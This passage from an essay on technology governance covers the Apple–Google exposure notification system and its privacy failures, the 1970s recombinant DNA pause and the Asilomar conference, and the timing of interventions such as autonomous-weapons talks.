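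A case in Germany shows what the Apple and Google design prevented. The country's official warning app used it, but many restaurants used a separate app, Luca, in which customers entered their contact details and scanned a code at the door. After a man fell to his death on leaving a restaurant in Mainz in November 2021, the police persuaded the local health office to release Luca's records and contacted 21 possible witnesses. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) reports that the health office and the restaurant both had to agree before anyone could decrypt the data, and that the law allowed its use only for tracing infections. The safeguards failed because people waived them, and according to 9to5Mac, the police apparently got the data by faking an infection at the restaurant.

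The design's privacy protections did not cover Android's system log. In early 2021 Joel Reardon, of the privacy firm AppCensus, discovered that Android phones also wrote the contact-tracing identifiers to this log, which hundreds of preinstalled apps could read. Reardon said deleting one line of code would fix the problem. The Markup's *Google Promised Its Contact Tracing App Was Completely Private* (2021) reports that he told Google in February, and that his colleague Serge Egelman said the company dismissed the problem until a journalist called in April. Google said it had started on a fix immediately. Nobody has found an app that collected the data.

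Protecting privacy also had drawbacks for public health, which researchers can only partly measure. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, estimated that the British app built on this system prevented about a million infections and 9,600 deaths in its first year. Their range for deaths was wide, from 4,600 to 13,000, partly because the app collected little data, all of it anonymous, so they had to estimate how many people followed its warnings. Some of the researchers worked for the agency that ran the app. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system* estimated that a similar system there prevented 64,000 cases in a year. These figures suggest that a health service could save many lives without a central list of contacts, but they can't show whether a central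 system would have saved more.

Governments had little choice but to accept Apple and Google's design for contact-tracing apps. Apple limited what ordinary apps could do with Bluetooth in the background, and Britain abandoned its own centralised app in June 2020 partly for that reason. In this case the companies used their control of phones to protect people from their governments, but they could also use it for a worse purpose, and voters can't remove them.

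The companies had promised to switch the system off, region by region, when it was no longer needed. By May 2023 it had stopped working in most of the 30 or more American states that had joined, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Exposure Notification System Guide*. No police force or tax office relied on the records, so none had a reason to object to the shutdown.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

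In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned Berg to ask what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and spread. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other scientists had made it much easier to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

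As far as anyone knows, everybody complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to risk. Scientists could do low-risk experiments on an ordinary lab bench, but riskier ones required sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments were not to be done. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines for the researchers it funded.

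The main objection to Asilomar is that the dangers turned out to be much smaller than people feared. Nobody has traced an outbreak to recombinant DNA research of this kind. In 1979 government scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli*, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The institutes had already begun to relax the rules, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. By then the restrictions had delayed some research on tumour viruses by years. James Watson, who discovered DNA's structure with Francis Crick, signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it.

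Hindsight bias, which Fischhoff demonstrated in students, makes this objection easy to overrate. In 1974 nobody had tested the bacteria. Suppose an escape would have done 1,000 times as much harm as delaying the research. The pause was then worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing an escape, and no one could responsibly have ruled that out. The later tests don't change that calculation, but they do show why the rules needed to be easy to relax, which fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can easily correct. Berg also argued that the scientists' openness earned public trust. In 1977 Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research and passed none, although lobbying by scientists was also a large part of the reason.

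The pause in recombinant DNA research addressed the argument that if one scientist held back, another would do the work anyway. Scientists who knew that all their rivals were also waiting could hold back and lose only time, not the race to publish. The agreement was possible because few laboratories could do the work, most depended on the same public funders, and there was hardly any industry yet. Genentech, the first large company to sell the technique's products, began only in 1976. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. None of the leading laboratories did so, and by then they had investors, customers and well-funded rivals.

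Asilomar did not address misuse, because the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union sent scientists to the conference while it was setting up Biopreparat, a secret programme whose laboratories later used the new genetic techniques to make disease organisms more dangerous. Those laboratories had no reason to follow a voluntary safety code.

### How early each one came

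| Intervention | Timing | What the people who wanted the technology gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | Before most laboratories could do the experiments | Some months, or several years for tumour viruses |
| Exposure notification | Before any app used the system | A central list of contacts |
| Blinding-laser protocol | After armies had prototypes | A weapon of little value |
| Facial-recognition limits | Almost two decades after police began using it | One group of suppliers, or searches within one city |
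| Microsoft's withdrawal | About three years after storage began | Some services, after moving the data |

The three early interventions changed what people built, while the two late ones mostly changed who supplied it or where people used it. Arthur's model would predict this, since police forces and an intelligence unit that already depend on a tool will pay a lot to keep it. But the early cases were also easier in other ways. Biologists wanted to avoid an epidemic as much as anyone, and generals could use rifles instead. Five famous cases aren't enough to separate the effect of timing from the effect of how much people wanted the technology.

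The talks on autonomous weapons also started early, but they have not produced binding limits. Diplomats first met in 2014, three years before the Pentagon set up Maven and eight years before drones became central to the war in Ukraine. They had time to act before most of today's systems existed, but the governments with the largest armies did not want to be bound. Armies have since bought many more drones, and with every year of talks they have had more to lose by giving up autonomy.
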